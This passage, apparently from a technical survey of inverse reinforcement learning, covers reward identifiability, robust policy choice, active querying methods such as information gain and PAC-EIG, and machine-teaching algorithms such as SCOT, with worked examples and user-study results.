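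Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On about 7,400 trips held back from training, the path model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for picking the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, and modelling paths rather than actions added little.

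The path model is less suitable when chance affects the outcome, because it can favour paths that were just lucky. Its usual successor is maximum causal entropy IRL, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the most popular formulation of IRL. In this model, the human maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably and chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far.

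### Different rewards, same behaviour

A model of noise eliminates the zero reward, but many other rewards still fit. Let c be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The amount subtracted for the next state at one step comes back at the following step, so over a whole run everything cancels except c for the starting state, which the human cannot affect. This is called potential shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that it leaves the probability of every action unchanged under the maximum-entropy model. Even unlimited demonstrations would therefore not separate R from R′. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), potential shaping is the only such ambiguity when the transition function and discount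 factor are fixed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, such as continuous ones, and adds that the reward can also take any value in situations that the human never gets into.

None of this matters while the robot stays where it learned. Suppose the left door of a hall leads to a kitchen and the right door to a cupboard, and a run ends in either room. Being in the kitchen is worth 1, and γ = 0.9. Setting c to −1 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere gives a shaped reward of 0.9 for going through the left door and 0 for being in the kitchen. Under both the true and the shaped reward, going left from the hall returns 0.9 and going right returns 0. If the robot then moves to a building where the doors are the other way round, it goes right under the true reward, to the kitchen, but left under the shaped reward, into the cupboard.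 Its regret, the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one, is 0.9.

Other ambiguities are less dangerous. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, although it matters if the robot has to weigh the reward against something else, such as how much it bothers the person. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step is harmless if all runs last equally long. If the robot can decide when to finish, a positive amount gives it a reason to delay finishing and a negative amount gives it a reason to stop early. Rewards in unvisited situations matter as soon as the robot can reach them.

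How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot with the wrong reward can still imitate a person, but it cannot understand that person's preferences.

### Acting when the reward stays uncertain

The feasible set is the set of all rewards that fit the evidence. Most methods pick one member and act as if it were the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy whose worst-case regret over the whole set is smallest. In the new building, if the only candidates are the reward for being in the kitchen and the reward for using the left door, a robot that commits to either door risks a regret of 0.9. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 0.45 under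 both candidates. The smallest worst-case regret also indicates whether the evidence is good enough. If 0.45 is too much to risk, the robot needs more information, because no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

The size of the feasible set depends on how much error the designer allows for. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a feasible set for an expert whose shortfall from the best possible return lies in a known range. This is more realistic than assuming perfection, but the set then includes more rewards. If the person in the two-room example might fall slightly short of the best return, the hall could be slightly better than the kitchen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) tries to compensate for imperfect demonstrations by combining several demonstrators, none of whom is optimal.

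A demonstration in a different setting can remove the ambiguity. If a person who went left to the kitchen goes right when the doors are swapped, they wanted the kitchen. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, if an expert fits the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider how to choose the settings for demonstrations when each one is hard to obtain. Their robot first goes through all the settings to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration in the setting where it has most left to learn about the parts of the reward that affect behaviour there. In their experiments, this method learned an equally transferable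 reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The theory assumes that the robot knows the relevant features and β. If the expert is less than optimal, the error bound increases in proportion to the shortfall. The expert must also want the same thing in every setting, which is plausible when a laboratory changes the friction of a table but less so when a driver moves from a test track to a city.

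With only one setting to learn from, the designer has to pick one of the equivalent rewards by convention. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in each state in advance. They compare two ways of planning for a new environment. Estimating the reward first and then planning passes any error in the estimate on to the plan. Solving both problems together cancels the leading part of that error, and results from a simulation of sepsis treatment matched the theory.

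Their result is about estimating the chosen reward accurately, and it relies on the choice being right. In the hall example, suppose the designer fixes the average at zero in every state. Each end room offers only one action, so its reward must be zero, which leaves 0.45 for the left door and −0.45 for the right. A robot that estimates these numbers perfectly will still walk into the cupboard in the new building. To correct this, it needs a demonstration with the doors swapped or prior knowledge that people care about rooms and not doors, and better statistics cannot replace either.

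### An expert who ignores the learner

All these methods assume that the expert acts as if no learner were watching. Ng and Russell's expert follows the best policy for the reward, and Abbeel and Ng's expert tries to do so. In the noisy models, the probability of an action or path depends on the reward and the environment but never on what the robot already believes. Ramachandran and Amir state the assumption explicitly. Their expert tries to collect reward rather than explore, and follows a policy that does not change with what happened earlier. A teacher who shows the robot one thing and then moves on to another does not follow such a policy. The models also treat errors as random, although people make systematic errors too.

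The taxi drivers fit the assumption well, since they were driving to earn a living, not to teach. The driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator fits it less well, because that driver was deliberately showing the algorithm a style. This caused no visible problem because the aim was to reproduce the style, and a clear demonstration of a style is still an example of it.

It can do harm when the robot needs to know how strong a preference is. Suppose the commuter, knowing that the robot is learning, takes the motorway on all ten trips to make the preference clear. Under the maximum-entropy model, increasing the weight on fast driving relative to quiet driving always makes the data more probable, so the estimate grows without limit unless the designer caps it. The robot learns the right road but far too strong a preference for it, and might accept a steep toll or a real risk of an accident to stay on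 the motorway. Yet the commuter had good reason to act this way, because doing a task well is not always the best way to teach it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later proved.

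## Robots that choose what to ask, from 2009

A commuter who drives the same route every day gives the robot many demonstrations with the same information. These may not show what the commuter would do if the motorway were closed. In active learning, the robot chooses which question to ask or which demonstration to request. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) brought this idea to IRL in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot starts from a short demonstration, then picks a state and asks the expert what they would do there.

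### Questions about a single situation

Asking where the reward is most uncertain does not work well, because very different rewards can lead to the same action. In a state with only one possible action, the expert's answer reveals nothing, however little the robot knows about the reward. Lopes and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty about the expert's behaviour. The robot draws a sample of reward functions from its belief and works out, for each one, how likely the expert would be to take each action in each state. It sorts these probabilities into intervals and computes their entropy,

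H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the sample in each interval. The entropy is 0 if the whole sample falls into one interval and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. The robot averages the entropy over the actions and asks about the state with the highest average.

In the simplest test, the expert could step left or right along a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, and the reward peaked at 0.15. The initial demonstration covered only the three positions at each end. The robot then asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly halving the remaining range each time. On a 15-by-15 grid with a single goal square in an unknown place, the robot needed about a third as many answers as one that asked about random squares. On a 10-by-10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward, choosing the questions brought no clear advantage, because an answer about one square revealed very little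 about the others.

The Boltzmann rule models the expert's answers and allows for occasional wrong ones. It treats each answer as if the expert were actually in the state asked about and acting. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum (2018) doubt that people are good at naming the best action for an isolated moment, since they rarely have to do so.

### What an answer is worth

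Most later methods score a question by its expected information gain, which is the amount by which the robot expects the answer to reduce the entropy of its belief. For a question q with possible answers c, this is

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(c | q) H(b′)

where b is the belief now and b′ is the belief after hearing c. The same quantity has a second form:

EIG(q) = H(c | q) − Σ b(r) H(c | q, r)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the reward, because the person's choice is partly random. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give reliably.

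Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. It can ask the person to walk to a goal from a place where the grass and the pavement are equally quick, or from one where the grass is a shortcut that adds 3 to the person's reward. Suppose also that walking on forbidden grass lowers that reward by 6, and that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

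| | Equal routes | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the grass if allowed | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of taking the grass if forbidden | 0.2% | 5% |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 0.81 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Uncertainty if the reward were known | 0.51 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.30 bits | 0.72 bits |

The robot should ask for the walk with the shortcut. If the person keeps to the pavement there, the robot's belief that grass is allowed falls to 0.05, compared with 1/3 after a pavement walk on equal routes.

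This ranking holds only for a literal human. A pedagogic human who is allowed on the grass walks on it from either starting place, so either walk would show the robot for certain whether the grass is allowed, and the robot gains nothing by arranging the shortcut. If the person is allowed on the grass but wants to keep the robot off it, they stay on the pavement both times. The better question then misleads the robot more, leaving it 95% sure of something false instead of 67% sure.

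### Requesting whole demonstrations

Drivers find it easier to drive for a minute in a simulator than to say how they would steer in each of a hundred unconnected snapshots. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied expected information gain to requests for whole demonstrations. The robot chooses a starting state and the expert demonstrates from there. To score a starting state, the robot samples rewards from its belief, simulates the demonstrations a Boltzmann-rational expert would give under each one, and measures how much each simulated demonstration raises the probability of the reward that produced it.

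An earlier rule, from 2023, requested demonstrations that passed through states where the expert's next action was hard to predict. Bajgar and colleagues built a six-by-six grid on which this rule fails. One corner is a "jail" that nobody can leave, so all five actions there have the same result and the expert picks among them at random. The robot can never predict the action, so it keeps requesting demonstrations from the jail forever. Expected information gain avoids this because it subtracts the uncertainty about the action that would remain if the robot knew the reward. In the jail, that is all of the uncertainty, so the expected gain is zero.

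For the same number of requests, the robot learned much more from whole demonstrations than from single actions. But a demonstration averaged 8.8 steps, and the robot learned more from that many separate questions than from one demonstration. Which is better therefore depends on how much effort each requires of the person.

The robot can also produce the behaviour itself. In Cui and Niekum's method, it shows a trajectory, and the person cuts it into segments and marks each one good or bad. The robot considers only trajectories that would be optimal under some reward it believes possible, since a path that zigzags to collect information would be hard to judge. The method models the person rather crudely, setting the chance that they mark an action as good equal to the Boltzmann probability of choosing that action. If four actions are equally good, each has only a 25% chance of a good mark,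 although a sensible person would approve of all four.

A person may also guess why the robot asked for a particular demonstration. If it asks them to start beside a patch of mud, they may think it is trying to learn about mud. They might normally cross a little mud to save time, but now go around it to show that mud is bad. The robot would then conclude that they dislike mud more than the detour. All these models leave out this effect, because they assume that the probability of a demonstration depends on the reward and the starting state, but not on the person's guess about why the robot asked.

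### Asking where a mistake would be costly

A robot can behave well without knowing everything about the reward. Suppose one action is better than the alternative, but the robot doesn't know whether the difference is 1 or 3. At β = 1, the expert takes the better action 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. Under Lopes and colleagues' rule, the robot may therefore ask about this state, although it should take the same action in either case.

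Brown, Cui and Niekum, in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), instead score a state by how badly the robot might do from there. Their measure is value at risk, the loss that the robot's policy will not exceed with a given probability, say 95%. If the robot has a 50% chance of losing 1 in one state and a 10% chance of losing 10 in another, the values at risk are 1 and 10, so it asks about the second state even though it is surer of its choice there. If the chance of losing 10 were 4%, the value at risk would drop to 0 and the robot would ignore the state, so the chosen percentage matters a lot. The loss may also come from a decision later on the route, in which case asking only about the starting state doesn't help.

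Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two ideas in a method called PAC-EIG. PAC stands for probably approximately correct. Here it means that the robot's regret is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ according to its own belief. The method works as follows:

1. The robot chooses in each state the action that it thinks most likely to be the best one.
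2. For each reward in a sample from its belief, it checks by how much every other action would beat that choice. It labels the choice correct if the other action is no better, approximately correct if the gap is smaller than ε(1 − γ), and not correct if it is larger.
3. It requests the demonstration that it expects to reveal most about these labels, updates its belief and starts again.

The threshold contains the factor 1 − γ because small losses add up. A loss of less than ε(1 − γ) at every step comes to less than ε in total, since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ).

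The guarantee rests on a lower limit for what the robot can learn. As long as no policy meets the target, there is a state where a single answer has an expected information gain of at least

δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so the expected number of requests is finite too. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already bounded the number of questions for a method modelled on binary search. The limit for PAC-EIG applies to experts who make mistakes, and it shrinks towards zero as β does, because a very unreliable expert's answers carry little information.

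The guarantee is useless as a practical forecast. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it allows about 1.5 trillion requests. In experiments on a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting states, a variant that gives more weight to states the robot expects to visit often reached the same target within 50 single-action answers. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as the risk-aware rule, so most of the variant's advantage came from the weighting. On a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, the risk-aware rule roughly matched the new methods.

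The guarantee also assumes that the robot knows β. If the person is less reliable than the robot assumes, or answers strategically, the robot's belief can meet the target even though its policy is poor.

### Comparing two trajectories

People who cannot steer a robot arm with seven joints can often say which of two movements they prefer. In a comparison question, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one. The usual model of this choice is again the Boltzmann rule, applied to the total reward of each trajectory. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters a lot.

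Under an established rule called volume removal, the robot chooses pairs of trajectories for which it considers both answers equally likely. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proved that showing the same trajectory twice gets the maximum score under this rule. Even when the trajectories differ, the rule can lead to questions such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Expected information gain gives the identical pair a score of zero, because the person would answer at random whatever their reward function.

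Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal". The model has a threshold d for the smallest difference a person notices. The probability of choosing trajectory 1 is

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the trajectories' total rewards, and similarly for trajectory 2. The remaining probability goes to "about equal". With d = 1, someone who values the two equally says so 46% of the time and picks each of them 27% of the time. If trajectory 1 is better by 3, they choose it 88% of the time, say "about equal" 10% of the time and choose the worse one 2% of the time.

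Their full method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward, then refines it with comparison questions. Each question carries a penalty for burdens such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question offers more information than its penalty. The designer therefore has to express a person's time in bits. In simulations, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task.

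Bıyık and colleagues proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as collecting them afterward. They argue that a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, while the robot can ask better questions once it has seen one. This is true of a literal human, who demonstrates the task without trying to teach. But a person who wants to teach can learn from the robot's questions what it is unsure about and choose a demonstration that addresses it, so the best time for them to demonstrate might be after a few questions.

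Two user studies used a Fetch robot, a mobile base with a seven-jointed arm. In one, 15 people taught it to reach for a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, given by steering the arm from a keyboard, and once with one demonstration and answers to 15 comparison questions. Bıyık and colleagues chose these numbers so that a simulated user would do about equally well with either method. The robot then performed the task in a new layout. Participants thought it did better when taught with questions and would rather use that system again, but they did not find it easier. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

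Many participants had struggled to steer the arm, which explains much of the difference. In several cases, the robot that learned only from demonstrations put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the robot than in training, the robot did not even reach for the goal.

The questions in that study came from volume removal. In the other study, 12 people answered 30 questions about the Fetch robot, half from volume removal and half from information gain, in random order and without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions easier. Participants in two simulated tasks also found them easier, and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. The researchers did not compare learned behaviour on the Fetch robot. Neither study tested a demonstration followed by information-gain questions, so the evidence for the complete method with real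 people is indirect.

### What people notice when they answer

Questions chosen to improve the robot's estimate of the reward can give the person a poor impression of its progress. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) attributes this to information gain, which favours pairs of trajectories that are equally good under the robot's current estimate. As the estimate approaches the truth, the person also finds the pairs equally good, and often mediocre, so the trajectories the robot shows don't improve even though its estimate does.

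The models of comparison assume that each answer depends only on the two trajectories and the reward, so they ignore how a person might react to the robot's questions. Someone who thinks the robot still carries coffee too close to a laptop might choose a path that swings much too wide, to correct it. The robot would then learn too strong a preference for distance. A tired person might always give the answer they think the robot expects, so that it becomes more certain and stops asking.

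People also overlook some features when they demonstrate a task, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from such demonstrations. The robot works out from them which features the person handled consistently. It keeps its belief about the weights of those features, discards what it had inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are near zero. Its questions then automatically focus on the neglected features, because those are the ones it is uncertain about. It also tells the person which features to look at.

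The answer model has a separate β for each feature:

P(A) = exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ(A)) / [exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ(A)) + exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ(B))]

If the robot asks the person to focus on the distance between the mug and a bystander, it sets β to zero for everything else. In simulation, the corrected belief improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% with few questions. In a user study, the corrected belief and the explanations each helped, and using both helped more. But the robot can learn the wrong preference if the person does not follow the instruction. If path A keeps the mug farther from the bystander but passes over the laptop, the person may choose path B to protect the laptop, and the robot will take this as a sign that they don't mind hot coffee near people.

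The number of questions needed also depends on how fine a distinction the robot has to make. In simulations reported in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random selection needed 958 questions to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, selection by information gain needed 563, and a rule called boundary lookahead needed 413. When the test contained only pairs that differed by a clearer margin, boundary lookahead needed about 50. Most of its 413 questions therefore went to close calls, which matter least to the person.

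### Choosing the setting

Sometimes no pair of trajectories in the robot's current surroundings can distinguish between two possible rewards. *CRED* (2026) describes a robot that also designs the surroundings. In a user study with six questions per task, the reward it learned for a tabletop task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended one, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. Participants received instructions on what to value, so the study measured how well the robot recovered an assigned preference rather than a personal one.

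Villin and colleagues studied a robot that chooses the settings in which it asks for demonstrations. They proved that once the robot has gone through all the available settings and starts to choose among them, the largest loss that the learned reward causes in any setting falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds about halves the loss. The number of settings affects only the length of the first pass. A robot that kept cycling through the settings might use most of its requests on ones where a demonstration would teach it nothing new.

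In a test with 100 random mazes, a robot that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took them in turn did after 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. However, that robot skipped the first pass, which the guarantee requires. The version with the first pass caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing among settings does not help if they all reveal the same things about the reward. If a new setting depends on something that none of the old ones revealed, further demonstrations cannot remove the resulting error.

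The robot often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, and the robot inferred that no reachable square was better than the others. A real person would probably behave differently. They might walk to the square nearest the goal and wait there to show where they were trying to go, and the robot would infer that the square itself was valuable.

### Asking by acting

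A robot can also ask a question through its actions while it works. If it parks a trolley across the pavement, the person must either cross the grass or take a long detour, and their choice is as informative as the walk with the shortcut.

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a robot and a human who act in the same environment and share a reward that only the human knows. At the start of each episode, the robot announces its policy. The human then chooses a best response, the policy that does best given the robot's. The robot's policy is part of the environment the human faces, so the robot can change the setting of the demonstrations by changing its policy.

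They proved that if the robot could make the human's actions lead anywhere it liked, then for some robot policy the human's best response would reveal the whole reward, except for its scale and an added constant. The robot cannot know that policy in advance, because it depends on the reward, but it can test any guess about the reward in a single episode. No real robot has this much control, and the proof also assumes that the human responds perfectly and that the robot can see the human's whole policy.

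Their algorithm for perfect responders requires less. After each episode, the robot keeps only the rewards under which all the human's responses so far were optimal. It picks one of these at random and follows the policy that would be best for both players if that reward were correct. If a wrong guess leads to a bad joint plan, the human's responses should eventually contradict it. As long as they do, the robot's average regret falls to zero.

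In one experiment, a robot and a simulated human moved a cart around a seven-by-seven grid with three hidden rewards worth 1, 2 and 3. At each step, the robot could unlock two of the four doors around the cart, and the human chose which way to push. After a few episodes, a robot that varied its policy had much lower regret than one that learned only from the human's response to its initial policy. Varying the policy also sped up learning when the human was Boltzmann-rational and the robot had to estimate β along with the reward. Planning is harder with such a human because the robot may not have a single policy that is best from every starting position.

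The human in this model considers what the robot is about to do in the current episode, but not what it will learn for the next one. A person who expected many more episodes might push the cart towards the largest reward even when the open doors made a smaller one the better choice, losing a little now so that the robot would open the right doors later. The robot, which assumes that the person is choosing the best action for the current doors, would then overestimate how much more the large reward is worth.

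## Algorithms that choose the best demonstrations, from 2012

A teacher already knows the answer and can pick examples that lead directly to it, while a robot that asks questions has to find the answer by elimination. Optimal teaching is the problem of finding the smallest set of examples from which a given learner will infer the right answer. Researchers call the size of that set the teaching dimension of the task for that learner.

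Suppose a person will walk up to k extra steps to avoid crossing a lawn, but crosses it if the detour is longer. The robot knows only that k is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. It can find k in ten questions by asking what the person would do at different lawns, halving the range each time. The person can instead show the robot k with two walks, one around a lawn where the detour is k steps and one across a lawn where it is k + 1. If k is 0 or 1,023, one walk is enough. The teaching dimension is two because no value of k needs more than two walks. It stays at two as the range widens, while the number of questions grows.

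Not every task gives the teacher this advantage. Suppose that at most one of 100 squares is dangerous. If one is dangerous, the teacher can show it with a single example, while a robot that asks about one square at a time may need 100 questions. If all of them are safe, the teacher also has to show all 100, because a robot that has seen 99 safe squares can't tell whether the last one is dangerous.

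The robot in these examples only rules out reward functions that the demonstrations contradict. It could learn from even fewer demonstrations if it took into account that a teacher chose them. If it knew that the teacher always shows the longest detour worth taking, one walk would be enough. In most algorithms for teaching IRL learners, the teacher chooses every demonstration for its effect, but the learner doesn't take that choice into account.

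### Demonstrating where the choice is close

Early research on optimal teaching dealt mainly with classification, where each example is an object and its label. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) extended optimal teaching to IRL. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) adapted the teaching dimension to noisy, sequential tasks, with a teacher who can switch policies to teach different parts of the environment.

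Cakmak and Lopes assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the teacher acts optimally. When the teacher takes action a in state s, the robot concludes that, for every other action b,

w·μ(s, a) ≥ w·μ(s, b)

where μ(s, a) stands for the feature expectations after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. The algorithm chooses demonstrations as follows:

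1. It draws a large number of random weight vectors within fixed limits.
2. For each possible starting state, it works out the optimal path and counts how many of the vectors would still satisfy every inequality after a demonstration of that path.
3. It demonstrates the path that leaves the fewest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the share of vectors left falls below a threshold.

This procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best next demonstration without looking further ahead. By a standard result, the number of vectors that n demonstrations chosen this way rule out is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the number that the best n would.

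On one map, a long light-coloured road and a short dark one lead to the same goal, and crossing dark ground takes the robot ten times as much energy as crossing light ground. The algorithm gives a single demonstration, starting where the two routes are almost equally good. The demonstration takes the long road, which shows quite precisely how bad dark ground is. A demonstration starting next to the goal would show almost nothing, since nearly any reward function would produce the same path. With random starting points, the robot needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do similarly well on two tasks with one goal, and about 8 times as many on two tasks with two goals.

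### How well people choose

Cakmak and Lopes then asked 80 people online to each teach one of the four tasks. Dark and light ground carried the same penalty in task 1, while dark ground carried ten times the penalty of light ground in task 2. Tasks 3 and 4 each had two goals. The goals were equally valuable in task 3, while one was worth twice as much as the other in task 4. When participants clicked on a square, the software drew the optimal path from there, so they couldn't show a wrong route and only had to choose where to start. The best teacher would win $4.

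Half of the participants were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half read an explanation that an informative path shows every type of terrain and starts where several routes are good options. In the table, uncertainty is the share of possible weight vectors that the demonstrations did not rule out.

| Task | Optimal teachers, no advice | Optimal teachers, with advice | Uncertainty, no advice | Uncertainty, with advice | Lowest possible |
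|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

With advice, 17 of 40 people found an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 5 of 40 without it. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence for each task is weaker because each group had ten people, and the drop in uncertainty was statistically significant only in task 2.

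Even with advice, more than half of the participants did not teach optimally. Some assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, some started very close to the goal, and some gave too few demonstrations. Those who succeeded did so because they understood the problem, not by luck. One of them, who had received no advice, described trying to include as many crossroads as possible. The study scored the demonstrations by what an idealised IRL learner could infer from them, so it shows how well people choose demonstrations for that learner, not for robots in general.

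### Covering every wrong reward

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) changed the goal from shrinking the set of possible weights to ruling out every reward that would make the robot behave wrongly. The demonstrations don't need to distinguish between rewards that lead to the same optimal policy.

Their example is a grid with two rows of three squares. The top left square is the exit, the top middle square is grey and all the others are white. A white square has reward w₀, a grey one has reward w₁, and γ = 0.9. The teacher's policy heads for the exit and avoids the grey square, even from the top right corner, where the way round takes four moves instead of two. For the way round to be at least as good,

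w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

which simplifies to w₁ ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀, or w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The white reward must also be zero or negative, because otherwise the robot would do better to stay on the grid and collect it. These two inequalities describe all the rewards under which the teacher's policy is optimal.

Suppose a white square carries a penalty of 1. A demonstration from the bottom right corner goes along the bottom row and up to the exit. An equally long route passes through the grey square, so the robot learns that the grey penalty is at least 1. This still allows values between 1 and 2.539, which are wrong. If the robot settles on 2 when the true penalty is 4, it will cut through the grey square when it starts from the top right corner, with a regret of 1.3. A single demonstration from the top right corner is enough because it establishes both lower limits, 1 and 2.539.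 The lawn example needs two walks because going round the grass gives only a lower limit on its penalty, and crossing it gives only an upper limit.

In larger tasks, each demonstration establishes some of the necessary inequalities, and the teacher wants the fewest demonstrations that together establish them all. This is the set cover problem from computer science. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

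1. It computes the optimal policy for the true reward and lists the inequalities that make this policy optimal.
2. It removes every inequality that follows from the others.
3. It generates optimal paths from each starting state and notes which of the remaining inequalities each path establishes.
4. It picks the path that establishes the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeats this until it has covered all of them.

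Brown and Niekum state that the greedily selected set is within a factor of 1 − 1/e of optimal. That factor properly applies to covering as many inequalities as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. When the teacher has to cover all of them, the usual guarantee for greedy selection is looser, and the set may be larger than the smallest possible one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

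The 2012 algorithm often stops too early because it measures uncertainty by counting how many random points fall inside the region of weights that are still possible. With many features, this region can be so thin that no points fall inside it, even though it contains many wrong rewards. Ties cause a similar problem. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the robot learns that their values are exactly equal. The possible weights then lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so the algorithm measures zero uncertainty even if the robot has learned nothing about the other features.

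Brown and Niekum compared the algorithms on 20 random grids with eight features, using single actions as demonstrations. They let the 2012 algorithm run until no further demonstration reduced its estimate of the uncertainty.

| Method | Actions shown | States where the robot then acted wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 algorithm, 100,000 random points | 5.2 | 31% | 9 minutes |
| 2012 algorithm, 10 million random points | 8.5 | 19% | Nearly 3 hours |
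| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10% | Almost none |

Random choice beat the 2012 algorithm here because it showed more actions. Brown and Niekum also used SCOT to evaluate robots that ask questions, on 100 random grids where each answer was a 20-step demonstration. The risk-aware rule, under which the robot asks about the situations where it might do worst, came close to SCOT's performance. In tasks of this kind, a robot that asks well may lose little without a teacher to choose its demonstrations, although the lawn example shows that the loss can be large.

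They also built a learner that expects teaching. Its model of the teacher multiplies the usual Boltzmann probabilities by a term for how instructive the demonstrations are:

P(D | r) ∝ exp(−λ gap(D, r)) × Π P(a | s, r)

The gap compares the demonstrations D with the set of the same size that SCOT would have chosen if r were the true reward. A large gap counts against r, because a good teacher with that reward would have chosen different demonstrations. Setting λ = 0 removes this penalty and leaves an ordinary literal learner. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, the learner that used the gap learned faster than the literal one. However, SCOT had chosen the demonstrations, so the teacher behaved just as the learner assumed. The human study gives reason to doubt that people would teach this way.

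### Adapting to the learner's progress

SCOT chooses all the demonstrations in advance and is designed for a learner that processes them together and treats every inequality as certain, but many learners don't work that way. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) reports that a 2021 study found SCOT did no better than random demonstrations in a driving simulation. This is probably because the learner adjusted its policy a little after each demonstration, so the order and repetition of the demonstrations mattered, and SCOT plans neither.

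Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed teachers for a learner that adjusts its reward weights as in maximum-entropy IRL, but after every demonstration. For example, if a demonstration includes less driving on grass than the learner's current policy would produce, the learner lowers its weight on grass.

An omniscient teacher knows the learner's weights and update rule, and chooses the demonstration that will bring the weights closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, so each halving of ε adds about the same number. The proof assumes that the learner can represent a good enough reward and that the available demonstrations can push its weights in roughly the right direction. The researchers also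 pointed out that such fast learning makes the learner easy to mislead.

A more realistic teacher knows neither the weights nor the update rule. Every five rounds, it watches the learner drive five times from each starting point. It then demonstrates on the road where the learner's reward differs most from the teacher's. The simulation had 40 roads of eight types. The learner could already avoid cars and stones but had not learned about grass, pedestrians or a lane reserved for cars with passengers. This teacher was almost as effective as the omniscient one, and the learner learned much faster from it than from random demonstrations.

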